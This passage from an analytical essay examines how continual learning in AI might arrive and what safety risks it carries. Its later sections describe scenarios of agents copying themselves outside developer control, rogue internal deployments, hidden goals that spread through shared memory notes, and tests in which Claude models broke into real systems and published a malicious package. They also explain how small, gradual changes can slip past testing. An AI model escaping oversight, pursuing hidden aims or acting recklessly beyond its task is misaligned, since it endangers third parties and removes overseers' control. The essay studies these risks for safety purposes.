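| GLM-5.3 Flash, own notes | 0.25 | nothing measurable |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, examples saved automatically | 0.44 | −0.02 |
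| GLM-5.3 Flash, told to save a program for each puzzle | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained weights | 0.57 | 0.29 |

The agents' own notes saved less than a simple program that stored the examples they had paid for, partly because of the harness. GLM wrote down a rule for every puzzle, but the harness loaded only six notes at a time and chose them before the next puzzle was known. GLM therefore saw the right rule only 40 of the 154 times a puzzle returned. Instructions to write, check and reuse one program per puzzle also worked for GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, which saved between 0.62 and 0.72 in three harnesses. The same instructions had no measurable effect on the much smaller Qwen model.

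The saved programs barely helped with new puzzles, as expected, since each contains the rule for only one puzzle. The 0.07 in the table could easily be due to chance. Training the weights helped with both old and new puzzles. The researchers let Qwen play, then trained an adapter to imitate what GLM would have done in the same situations. Qwen solved between 13 and 26 of the 100 new puzzles before training and between 47 and 52 afterwards. Some of this gain came from learning to operate the harness, since the untrained model solved 31 without it. The method also needs a stronger model as a teacher, which an agent at the frontier would not have, and the teacher here had expert instructions.

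### Twelve hours on one task

*EdgeBench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, measures improvement within a single long task. Its 134 tasks include writing software, analysing scientific data and proving theorems. Agents work on each for at least 12 hours, submitting attempts and getting feedback. The average of their best scores so far follows a log-sigmoid curve,

S(t) = Sₘₐₓ / (1 + (h/t)^β)

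where t is the time spent, Sₘₐₓ is the score that the curve approaches, h is the time needed to reach half of it, and β sets how steeply the score rises. With Sₘₐₓ = 60, h = 1 hour and β = 0.5, the score is 30 after one hour, 40 after four and 48 after 16. Curves of this form fitted five models over 12 hours, four models over 28 hours on 80 of the tasks, and two models over 72 hours on 18 of them.

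Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, so the exact formula matters less than the general shape. The average is smooth, but on single tasks agents often made no progress for hours and then improved suddenly. When an agent using GPT-5.5 had to reproduce a published analysis of gravitational waves, only 27 of its 224 submissions raised its best score by a tenth of a point or more. An agent can therefore improve suddenly at the particular job an employer cares about, even if the average across tasks rises gradually.

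An agent's best score so far can never fall, and it tends to rise with more attempts even if the agent learns nothing. ByteDance's researchers checked for this by running Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks for 12 hours each, either continuously or as six separate two-hour attempts with only the best one counting. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the best separate attempts 36.1, so experience added about seven points. In another test, increasing the context window from 200,000 to a million tokens added 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after 12, although the agent could save files with either window.

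On 18 tasks where every model's first attempts scored about the same, the leading models' improvement over two hours of work roughly doubled every three months from September 2025. These agents learned through their context and files, so this kind of learning has been improving incrementally, as the piecemeal view predicts. However, a more capable model would probably achieve more in two hours even if it were no better at learning from feedback.

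### Scores on one component and scores on another

If one mechanism produces all four components, systems that do well on one should tend to do well on the others. These benchmarks can't yet test this, because each covers only some of the components.

| Benchmark | Persistent memory | Skill acquisition | Personalization | Resistance to forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual Learning Bench | Yes | Yes | No | In part, when conditions change |
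| AgentCL | Yes | Yes | No | In part, through interference from irrelevant experience |
| Continual-ARC | Yes | Yes | No | In part, when puzzles return after a gap |
| EdgeBench | Within one run | Within one task | No | No |

No published study appears to have correlated scores on all four. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding and Wu, 2026) comes closest, but it compares different abilities within persistent memory. It tests six memory systems on 56 histories in which something challenges an established fact. For example, a user might say that they have changed gyms, or an unreliable source might only suggest it. Plasticity is a system's accuracy when it should accept the change, and stability is its accuracy when it should keep the old fact.

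Plasticity and stability tended to rise together in the published scores, with a correlation of about 0.91 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 would be none). Ding and Wu also sorted the results by type of question, such as what the current fact is, what it was before and who reported the change. The correlations between scores on these types averaged 0.78, and the lowest was 0.43.

The correlation of 0.78 gives only weak support to the single-breakthrough view. With only six systems, its 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.97. The correlation could also be explained more simply by how much of the original conversation each system kept. Systems that kept more generally did better, and a model that could read the whole conversation scored 88.8% overall, about the same as the best memory system.

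Evidence on skill is weaker still. Dong and colleagues tested eight memory methods on Qwen3-8B. Averaged over the five sets of problems that all eight attempted, the methods' scores during a series had a correlation of about 0.56 with their scores on new problems. With only eight methods, that correlation could be chance. Continual-ARC shows a clearer difference between the two abilities, since GLM's saved programs helped a great deal with practised puzzles and hardly at all with new ones.

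### A test of all four components

A better test would score many systems on each component separately. *SCLATE* (2026) already runs ten models in three harnesses on shared benchmarks, with either the harness's own memory or one of three external ones, for 120 possible combinations. It reports that models differ widely in how they use the same harness and memory. The test would also have to include systems that update their weights, which Continual Learning Bench has not yet tested.

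Comparing different ways of learning in the same model is more informative than comparing different models, because a more capable model may do better on every component for reasons unrelated to how it learns. If the methods that most improved one model's memory also most improved its skills and personalization, that would suggest a shared mechanism. If the correlation appeared only between models, general ability would be the more likely cause. Correlations near zero would favour the view that continual learning is a family of partial capabilities, if the scores were reliable.

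Reliability matters because noise hides real correlations. For two scores with independent errors,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the shares of the variation in each score that reflect real differences between systems. If half the variation in both is noise, a true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.4. Researchers would therefore have to run each system many times, and Continual Learning Bench already costs up to $63 for a single run through its six series.

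The personalization score would be the hardest to collect. Asawa suggests personalization as a direction for future versions of the benchmark, but says language models are notoriously poor at simulating the users such a test would need.

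## How reasoning, long context and tool use arrived

No benchmark yet shows whether the components of continual learning improve together, so forecasters often argue from precedent. Language models can now reason, use long documents and operate other software, at least in part, though critics once said they could not. Patel compares continual learning with in-context learning, assuming that such abilities arrive in weak forms and improve over years. The record only partly supports him, because reasoning improved very suddenly by some measures.

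### Reasoning

In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues gave models eight sample problems with the working written out (*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*). Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, then solved 56.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 17.9% when the samples contained only answers. A version with 8 billion parameters did slightly worse with the working than without it. The steps themselves mattered, since another large model did no better than with answer-only samples when it printed a row of dots in place of the working, or gave its answer first and the working afterwards.

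Two months later, *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trained a model on its own reasoning. The model attempted thousands of questions, and a program kept the reasoning that led to correct answers. When the model got a question wrong, the program gave it the answer and asked for reasoning that led there. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on both sets of reasoning, then repeated the process with the improved version. A 6-billion-parameter model scored 72.5% on a test of common sense, about the same as a model 30 times as large that had been trained to answer directly. The researchers noted that their method approximates reinforcement learning.

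The main ideas behind reasoning models were therefore public two and a half years before OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports results on AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest American high school students. With one attempt per problem, the company's earlier GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems, o1-preview solved 44.6%, and the full o1, released that December, solved 74.4%.

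Rivals followed quickly. Google had an experimental reasoning model by December, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how an early version, R1-Zero, learned by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without human examples of reasoning. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% in one training run. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics.

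### The same release on five scales

The size of the o1 jump depends on the measure. OpenAI published the figures in the first four rows of this table. The last row comes from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which combines many benchmarks into one index.

| Measure | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt per problem | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| Programming contests, percentile among human entrants | 11th | 62nd | 89th |
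| Graduate-level science questions | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| General academic knowledge | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 128.9 | 135.2 | 142.3 |

General knowledge hardly changed, partly because GPT-4o had left little room for improvement. People who compared the models' answers did not prefer o1-preview on some language tasks, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* describes its scores on the ARC puzzles as modest.

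Percentages can also make steady progress look sudden. Epoch AI's index of mathematics benchmarks assumes that

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Take a = 1 and let a model's ability rise in equal steps, from 3 below the difficulty of a question to 1 below, 1 above and 3 above. Its chance of success goes from 5% to 27%, 73% and 95%. The middle step looks like a leap, although ability rose by the same amount each time. This doesn't explain away o1, however. On the same scale, the rise from 9.3% to 44.6% is about two units, a whole step, in a single release.

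The change looked smoother inside the companies. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy rose steadily each time it multiplied the computing power used for training or for answering. Customers saw this progress only when the company released a model. DeepSeek's model also improved over a run of 10,400 training steps, though its score jumped at step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum answer length.

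### Whether overall progress sped up

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 a year afterwards. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times. The interval for its date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending just before o1-preview came out. Reasoning models could still be the cause, because the analysis required the two trend lines to meet. If scores jump and then rise faster, this requirement makes the lines meet before the jump, so the estimated date is too early.

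Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dropped this requirement and fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models. Separate lines fitted best on three of four measures: the index, a set of mathematics benchmarks, and the length of task that models can complete half the time. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep. On any single measure, though, some smoothly accelerating curves fitted well too. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* had already cautioned that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single break suggests.

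The fourth measure, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. It has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. But the three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so progress may not have sped up as much in work like the bookkeeper's correspondence.

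Some people expected the faster trend to be temporary. Popst, commenting on the Alignment Forum, suggested that companies were scaling up expensive methods from a very low starting point. Patel cited an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that reinforcement learning would need about a million times as much computing power to produce a gain similar to that between two GPT generations. GPT-6 Astra's results, which OpenAI credits partly to reinforcement learning, came nine months later, so no such limit had stopped progress by then.

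### Long context

Long context windows were advertised well before they were useful. Rickard's *The Context Length Observation* lists windows of 2,048 tokens for GPT-3 in 2020 and 4,096 for GPT-3.5 in 2022. GPT-4's window grew from 8,192 to 128,000 tokens during 2023. By May 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 2 million. Google DeepMind also had a 10-million-token version but did not release it because of the cost, according to Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference*.

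The longest context windows grew about 30-fold a year from mid-2023 to mid-2025. At that rate, they would have grown from Gemini's 2 million tokens to hundreds of millions by March 2026. Instead, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) found that the three leading companies all offered about 1 million tokens that month.

Meanwhile, models got much better at using their context windows. Epoch AI estimated the longest text each model could handle at 80% accuracy, averaging results from a test of story comprehension and a test of finding a particular passage in a long conversation.

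| Model | Release | Advertised window, in tokens | Length at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 2,000,000 | 6,900 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 200,000 | 19,600 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10,000,000 | 460 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 126,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1,000,000 | 877,000 |

These estimates are rough, and the last one depends heavily on which test is used. The passage-finding test in the table contained one decoy. With seven decoys, the same Gemini model stayed above 80% only at the 8,000-token setting.

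On the harder version, scores jumped at least as much as they did with o1. With a million tokens of text, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5% and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, scored 65.1%, according to AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*. The larger Opus 4.6 scored 78.3%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 36.6%. CodingFleet's *Context window lie* reports that the next Opus model, 4.7, fell to 32.2%, while GPT-5.5 reached 74.0%.

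Reasoning over long texts improved later than recall. On GraphWalks, which tests whether a model can follow links through a network, Opus 4.6 scored about 40% with a million tokens, Opus 4.8 68.1% and Mythos 5 79.4%. A company could therefore have truthfully announced a million-token window in 2024, good recall in early 2026 and good reasoning a few months later.

Even then, long context was more dependable for some uses than others. Chroma's *Context Rot* had tested 18 earlier models and found that they became less reliable with longer inputs, even on simple tasks. In a simulated vending machine business that Epoch AI describes, models sometimes lost large sums well before their context windows were full. Cost also limited the use of long context. Willison (2026) pointed out in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* that when Anthropic began charging its standard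 price for the whole million tokens in March 2026, its two main rivals still charged extra for long prompts.

### Tools

In an early experiment with tools, Wei and colleagues had a program redo the arithmetic in PaLM's written working, which raised its score on the school problems only from 56.9% to 58.6%. In February 2023, Meta's Toolformer trained a model to decide when to call a calculator or a search engine. That June, OpenAI introduced function calling, which let developers describe their own tools to a model, which could then send requests for their software to carry out.

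These methods need a programmer to connect each tool. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by reading the screen, moving the mouse and typing. OpenAI followed with a similar agent, Operator, in January 2025. The standard test of this ability is OSWorld, which has 369 tasks involving files, spreadsheets and other programs, according to gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8*. The figures below combine that site's reports with GReverse's *How Claude's Computer Use Accuracy Soared from 15% to 72.5%* (2026) and CodingFleet's *Claude Fable 5 complete review*. The last column gives the chance of completing ten tasks in a row, if all are equally hard and independent.

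| Date | Model | OSWorld score | Ten in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9% | almost zero |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 1% |
| February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | 4% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% | 20% |

People score 72.4% on the benchmark. Its maintainers fixed more than 300 faults in July 2025, so the first score is not strictly comparable with the others. After that, the score rose by about a third in nine months, while the chance of finishing ten tasks in a row rose about twentyfold. A firm using an agent to close its books, which takes many such steps, would notice the second change much more.

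Several companies reached the human score at about the same time. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* lists Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at 73.1% and GPT-5.4 at 75%. Researchers have since moved to new versions of the test. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scores 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, shows how much a new model's lead can depend on the benchmark. The model scored 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1, while the best of the compared models scored 87.2%. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, it scored 41.3%, and none of the others exceeded 21.3%.

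### From demonstration to reliable use

The table separates the stages for each ability. Use counts as reliable once a model scored about 78% or more on the main test for that ability. The tests are AIME for reasoning, finding a passage among seven decoys in a million tokens for long context, and OSWorld for tool use. The date of the first useful product is partly a matter of judgement.

| Ability | First demonstration | First useful product | Reliable use | First similar product from a rival |
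|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | January 2022 | September 2024, 32 months later | January 2025, 4 months after the product | December 2024, 3 months after the product |
| Million-token context | Early 2024 | May 2024, within months | March 2026, 22 months after the product | November 2024, 6 months after the product |
| Operating a computer | October 2024 | September 2025, 11 months later | June 2026, 9 months after the product | January 2025, 3 months after the demonstration |

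Rivals took three to six months to copy each capability, which supports Patel's expectation that they would copy continual learning quickly. The other intervals have no common pattern. Reasoning took years to become a product and then months to become reliable, while long context did the reverse.

The three histories also overlap. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could handle about 2,300 tokens at 80% accuracy when it answered directly and 11,200 when it could reason first. Three other models improved between fourfold and eightfold when they could reason first. So training models to reason also improved long-context performance, which forecasters had counted as a separate ability. On the single-breakthrough view, one advance would similarly improve the components of continual learning. But training models to reason depended on problems with checkable answers, which personalization mostly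 lacks.

### Three cases chosen with hindsight

Patel also argued from precedent that general understanding, learning from a few examples and reasoning had each once looked like the last obstacle to human-level AI, but that after researchers largely solved each one, more turned out to be missing. He expected the same to happen with continual learning by 2030. He added that earlier feedback loops, such as learning from users' conversations, had not given any company a lasting lead.

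However, people choose such cases after the abilities have arrived, so a list of them leaves out abilities that are still missing, such as general household robotics. It can also leave out sudden successes, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which in 2020 predicted protein structures far better than earlier methods.

Hindsight also affects where we start each history. Almost every success has weak forerunners, and *STaR* looks like the start of reasoning models mainly because o1 followed. By the same standard, continual learning was first demonstrated long ago, with replay and elastic weight consolidation. Its slow early stage may therefore be mostly over, and the next release could resemble o1's in September 2024.

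Three cases would be weak evidence even if they were a fair sample. If every possible frequency of sudden arrivals seems equally likely before looking at any cases, then after n cases, of which s were sudden, the chance that the next is sudden is (s + 1)/(n + 2). That is 20% if all three arrived gradually, and 40% if reasoning counts as sudden, so the choice of measure for reasoning alone can double the estimate. The cases also influenced one another, which makes them even weaker evidence than this calculation implies.

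### Gains that continue after release

Continual learning could also differ from all three precedents, because a system that learns in use keeps improving while rivals copy it. The released version of o1 did not improve with use. If a system's ability grew by 1% a week during the four months a rival needed to catch up, it would be 18% more capable than at the start. At 10% a week, it would be five times as capable.

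Such growth may not last. Patel suspects that the benefit follows a power law in the number of copies. If ability rose as the 0.1 power of that number, for example, a thousand times as many copies would only double ability. The improvement that ByteDance measured over long tasks also levelled off.

One of the precedents did involve compounding, but before release. In *STaR*, each improved model wrote better training material for the next. Unless the model was shown the answers to problems it had failed, it learned nothing from them, and the process stopped once it could solve no new ones. Reinforcement learning with more computing power later took the same idea much further, so an early plateau is weak evidence of a permanent one. The precedents are better evidence of how soon rivals would have their own continual learner than of how far ahead the first one would be by then.

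## Which parts of continual learning dangerous scenarios need

A model that improves with use could also become more dangerous, which is one reason it matters how quickly such models arrive. How much more dangerous depends on what the harm requires. A capable model may need a day to break into a computer system, but an agent pursuing its own plan for a year would have to remember what it had already done.

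### Four scenarios

In the scenario *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), AI speeds up AI research before the models learn every day, and speeds it up further once they do. With Agent-1, which knows a great deal but does badly at even simple long tasks, the fictional company OpenBrain makes progress on algorithms 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI. Progress is 3 times as fast with Agent-2, whose weights OpenBrain updates every day, and 4 times as fast with Agent-3, whose long-term memory consists of lists of numbers instead of text.

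*AI 2027* also describes an agent that could sustain itself outside its developer's control. OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to copy itself to other servers and keep running there, though nobody knows how well it would do over several weeks. The tests don't show that it would want to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models' abilities and risks, has looked for a smaller version of this, in which an agent runs without permission on an AI company's own computers. According to BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, METR concluded that agents in early 2026 could start such a "rogue deployment", but that it would probably fail once anyone investigated. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* says the likely motive comes from training that rewards models for convincing people they have solved a problem. For example, an agent might take extra computing power just to finish a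 job.

A third possibility is an agent that pursues a hidden aim across many sessions. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) suggests three ways such an aim could arise. An agent that learns from its work may pick up whatever the work rewards, just as people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time. It may also reflect on conflicting instructions and settle on a goal its developers did not intend. Or it may acquire the goal from other copies of itself through shared memory.

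In large-scale cyber misuse, people supply the goal. Smith (2025) reports that Anthropic stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mainly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven kinds of misuse, including cyber operations, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In *AI 2027*, Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can work at once.

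### What each scenario requires

| Scenario | Persistent memory | Skill acquisition | Personalization | Resistance to forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | Helpful: agents can resume long projects, but people and files also keep the results | Helpful: agents could improve between releases, but developers can retrain them instead | Unnecessary: the work doesn't depend on one person's preferences | Helpful: frequent retraining adds up only if old skills survive |
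| Agent sustains itself | Required: it has to keep track of its situation for weeks | Helpful: conditions change, and its developer no longer updates it | Unnecessary: it has no user to suit | Unnecessary if its weights stay fixed |
| Hidden aim across sessions | Required: each session has to build on earlier ones | Helpful: learning at work could create the aim, but original training could too | Unnecessary: the aim doesn't come from a user's preferences | Unnecessary if the aim is in notes or fixed weights |
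| Large-scale cyber misuse | Helpful: the people in charge can keep records themselves | Helpful: a capable model already has many of the skills | Helpful only for fraud aimed at particular people | Unnecessary if its weights stay fixed |

These entries are judgements, since nobody has tested the scenarios by removing one component from a real system. They also depend on how ambitious the scenario is. Agents may double the pace of research without learning new skills on the job, but replacing the researchers is harder. In *AI 2027*, a sense of which experiments are worth running is hard to train because feedback is slow and data is scarce. An agent that had to survive for a year would also need to adapt more than one that had to survive for a weekend.

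Persistent memory is the only component marked as required, and text files already supply much of it.

### Break-ins by models with fixed weights

Events in 2026 show how much harm is possible without the other components. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to retrieve a secret from a simulated target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a setup error had given it to them. There is no sign that any of these models updates its weights during use. In each run, one copy worked alone for about 10 to 34 hours.

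In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic found that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and pursued the task recklessly. It found no coordination between copies, no goals beyond the task and no attempt at concealment. A model can therefore do serious damage within a day or so, using only what it learned in training and what is in its context.

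The incidents provide little evidence about aims that last for months, because no run lasted two days. The conditions were also unusual, because the models had been told to carry out an attack and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on released models. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

A model's earlier conclusions in a run may have affected its later judgement. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the preceding history, the copies were much more likely to recognize that a system was real. An agent that saved this kind of mistaken conclusion in its notes could carry it into the next job, whereas a model without notes would start afresh.

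### Faster research at Anthropic

METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its employees for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

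A rough calculation makes this comparable with *AI 2027*, where better algorithms account for about half of AI progress and computing power for the rest. Suppose the same is true of Anthropic and computing power contributes at its old rate. If AI's help alone raised overall progress to 1.8 times the old pace, the multiplier m for algorithms satisfies

½ + ½m = 1.8

so m = 2.6. That is close to the 3 that OpenBrain reaches in January 2027 with a model it updates every day. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, likewise puts METR's finding several months ahead of the scenario.

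The estimate is very uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for the overall acceleration, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The figure is 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. At 1.1, the multiplier for algorithms would be at most 1.2. METR also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Even the central estimate doesn't show that research can speed up without learning from experience. Anthropic's researchers remember which experiments failed and use what they learn to train the next model, so the models don't have to do that learning themselves. The evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, and an agent's inability to learn on the job may hold it back more in other work.

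### How partial forms could matter

An agent may need only written notes to keep an aim across sessions. As *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out, an agent with a memory file can save a conclusion about its goals and act on it in later sessions. If many copies share the file, they can all act on that conclusion. This requires only a harness that lets agents write to persistent storage, not a new algorithm.

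Text notes are still safer than weight updates in most respects, because monitoring software can check them and developers can delete them if the agent's behaviour drifts too far from the tested model's. The essay's greater concerns are unbounded updates, which can make a model differ from its tested version without limit, and memories that nobody can read. But text is easier to copy, so an agent's acquired goals could spread without anyone copying the model's weights.

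Weight updates introduce another danger if they arrive before good protection against forgetting. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* notes that a model's safety training is stored in the same weights as its other abilities. A model that forgets old skills could therefore stop refusing harmful requests. Researchers have already found that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training.

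Resistance to forgetting therefore matters for safety, even though most of the scenarios don't require it. A model that learned new skills well but retained old ones poorly could be more dangerous than one that did both well. If continual learning is a family of partial capabilities, such a model is quite possible, so the order in which those capabilities arrive affects the risk.

Personalization adds little to the danger by comparison. A bookkeeping agent that knows how its manager likes to receive bad news is more useful, but hardly more capable of causing harm.

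### The last missing component

Piecemeal progress could still lead to a sudden rise in risk. Suppose a dangerous scenario needs three abilities, and an AI system scores 8, 8 and 2 on them out of 10. If no ability can make up for another, the system's overall score is 2, the score of its weakest ability. Improving the two strong abilities would have no noticeable effect. But if one release then raised the weak ability to 8, the overall score would quadruple. The jump could be larger if the other abilities had advanced further by then.

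Thomas Kwa of METR applies similar reasoning to AI research. If half of a team's time goes to work other than coding, and that work is a strict bottleneck, even instant coding can at most double useful output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. The effect of an improvement depends greatly on whether the bottleneck is strict. If the three abilities could fully substitute for one another, so that the overall score was their average, the same release would raise it from 6 to 8, an increase of only a third.

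The evidence from Anthropic suggests that other things can often substitute for continual learning. Researchers and repeated retraining made up for the models' inability to learn on the job, and in the break-ins the models already had the skills they needed. Since persistent memory also exists in a useful form, none of the four scenarios seems to require a missing component before it can happen at all.

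More ambitious versions could require a threshold level of continual learning. An agent outside its developer's control has no researchers to retrain it, so it would have to acquire new skills by itself or do without them. A company that replaced all its researchers with AI would also lose the people who now do much of the learning. In either case, a new ability to learn on the job could remove a strict bottleneck. A commenter on *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that nobody knows how much continual learning, or how good, would be enough. Developers might therefore cross the threshold without knowing where it was.

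### Testing a model that keeps changing

Companies now test a model before release and publish the results in a system card. In her 2026 talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, the AI researcher Stephanie Chan argues that this practice depends on the model staying fixed. Like Yejin Choi, she doubts that the results still apply once the model starts to change, and she says the tests are too expensive to repeat continually. Much of safety training has the same limitation, because it is a large, expensive stage that developers complete before release.

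In one of Chan's hypothetical cases, every Fortune 500 company has its own model and updates it every minute, producing 720,000 new versions a day. Running the same tests more often might also lead a model that learns from its surroundings to adapt to the tests. If feedback from a test affected what the model learned, the test would become part of its training.

Chan suggests some methods that might still work. Classifiers can check a model's behaviour while people are using it, and some do this with little compute by reading the model's internal activity. Testers can also check whether a model behaves consistently when the right answer keeps changing. A self-driving car should follow traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. A bookkeeping agent should likewise treat the builder's disputed invoice like any other customer's, whatever the firm's current policy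 on reminders. Chan cautions that these methods are probably insufficient and that researchers have not yet applied them to continual learning.

The problem can arise without any change to a model's weights, because notes can also alter what the model does. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that testers could fabricate a memory store as large as a real one, but would struggle to reproduce months of events that led to one another.

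Fixed weights also help investigators after something goes wrong. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from chosen points in the record of its break-in, changing the evidence to see whether it would act differently. If the model had been updating its weights, the company would have needed a saved copy of the weights from each point.

Chan also suggests that developers might adapt methods such as elastic weight consolidation to protect a model's central values while its knowledge of the world changes. If this worked, progress on preventing forgetting would make it safer to let models learn.

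### Time to respond, or risk without an alarm

If the components arrive in stages, developers can study weak versions before strong ones exist. After the break-ins, Anthropic built tests that recreated parts of them. In a simulation of its own case, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The company is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour, but it can now measure the failure and try to reduce it. Developers could similarly practise finding and correcting bad lessons in early agents that keep readable notes.

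However, the same incidents show that a warning can go unnoticed. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. One of the break-ins happened in January 2026, but the company found it only in August because its first search of about 141,000 records had missed some relevant ones.

Gradual acceleration is even harder to notice than a break-in. In a May review, METR (2026) criticized an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

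People also disagreed about a second threshold, for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Early in November Anthropic said it might soon meet this threshold, while *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argued that it already had. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

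Testing only for large changes between versions can also miss a series of small ones. Suppose each update makes a harmful action 10% more common, and testers investigate only if the rate rises by at least 20% from one version to the next. After ten updates, the action would be about 2.6 times as common without triggering an investigation. If the testers instead compared each version with the original model, they would investigate after the second update, when the rate would be 21% higher.

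Outsiders may see less of this than developers do. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* says it is plausible that companies will keep agents with unbounded updates mostly for internal use and release tested snapshots of them. The public would then see a series of finished models and rely on the companies or reviewers such as METR to learn what changed between them.
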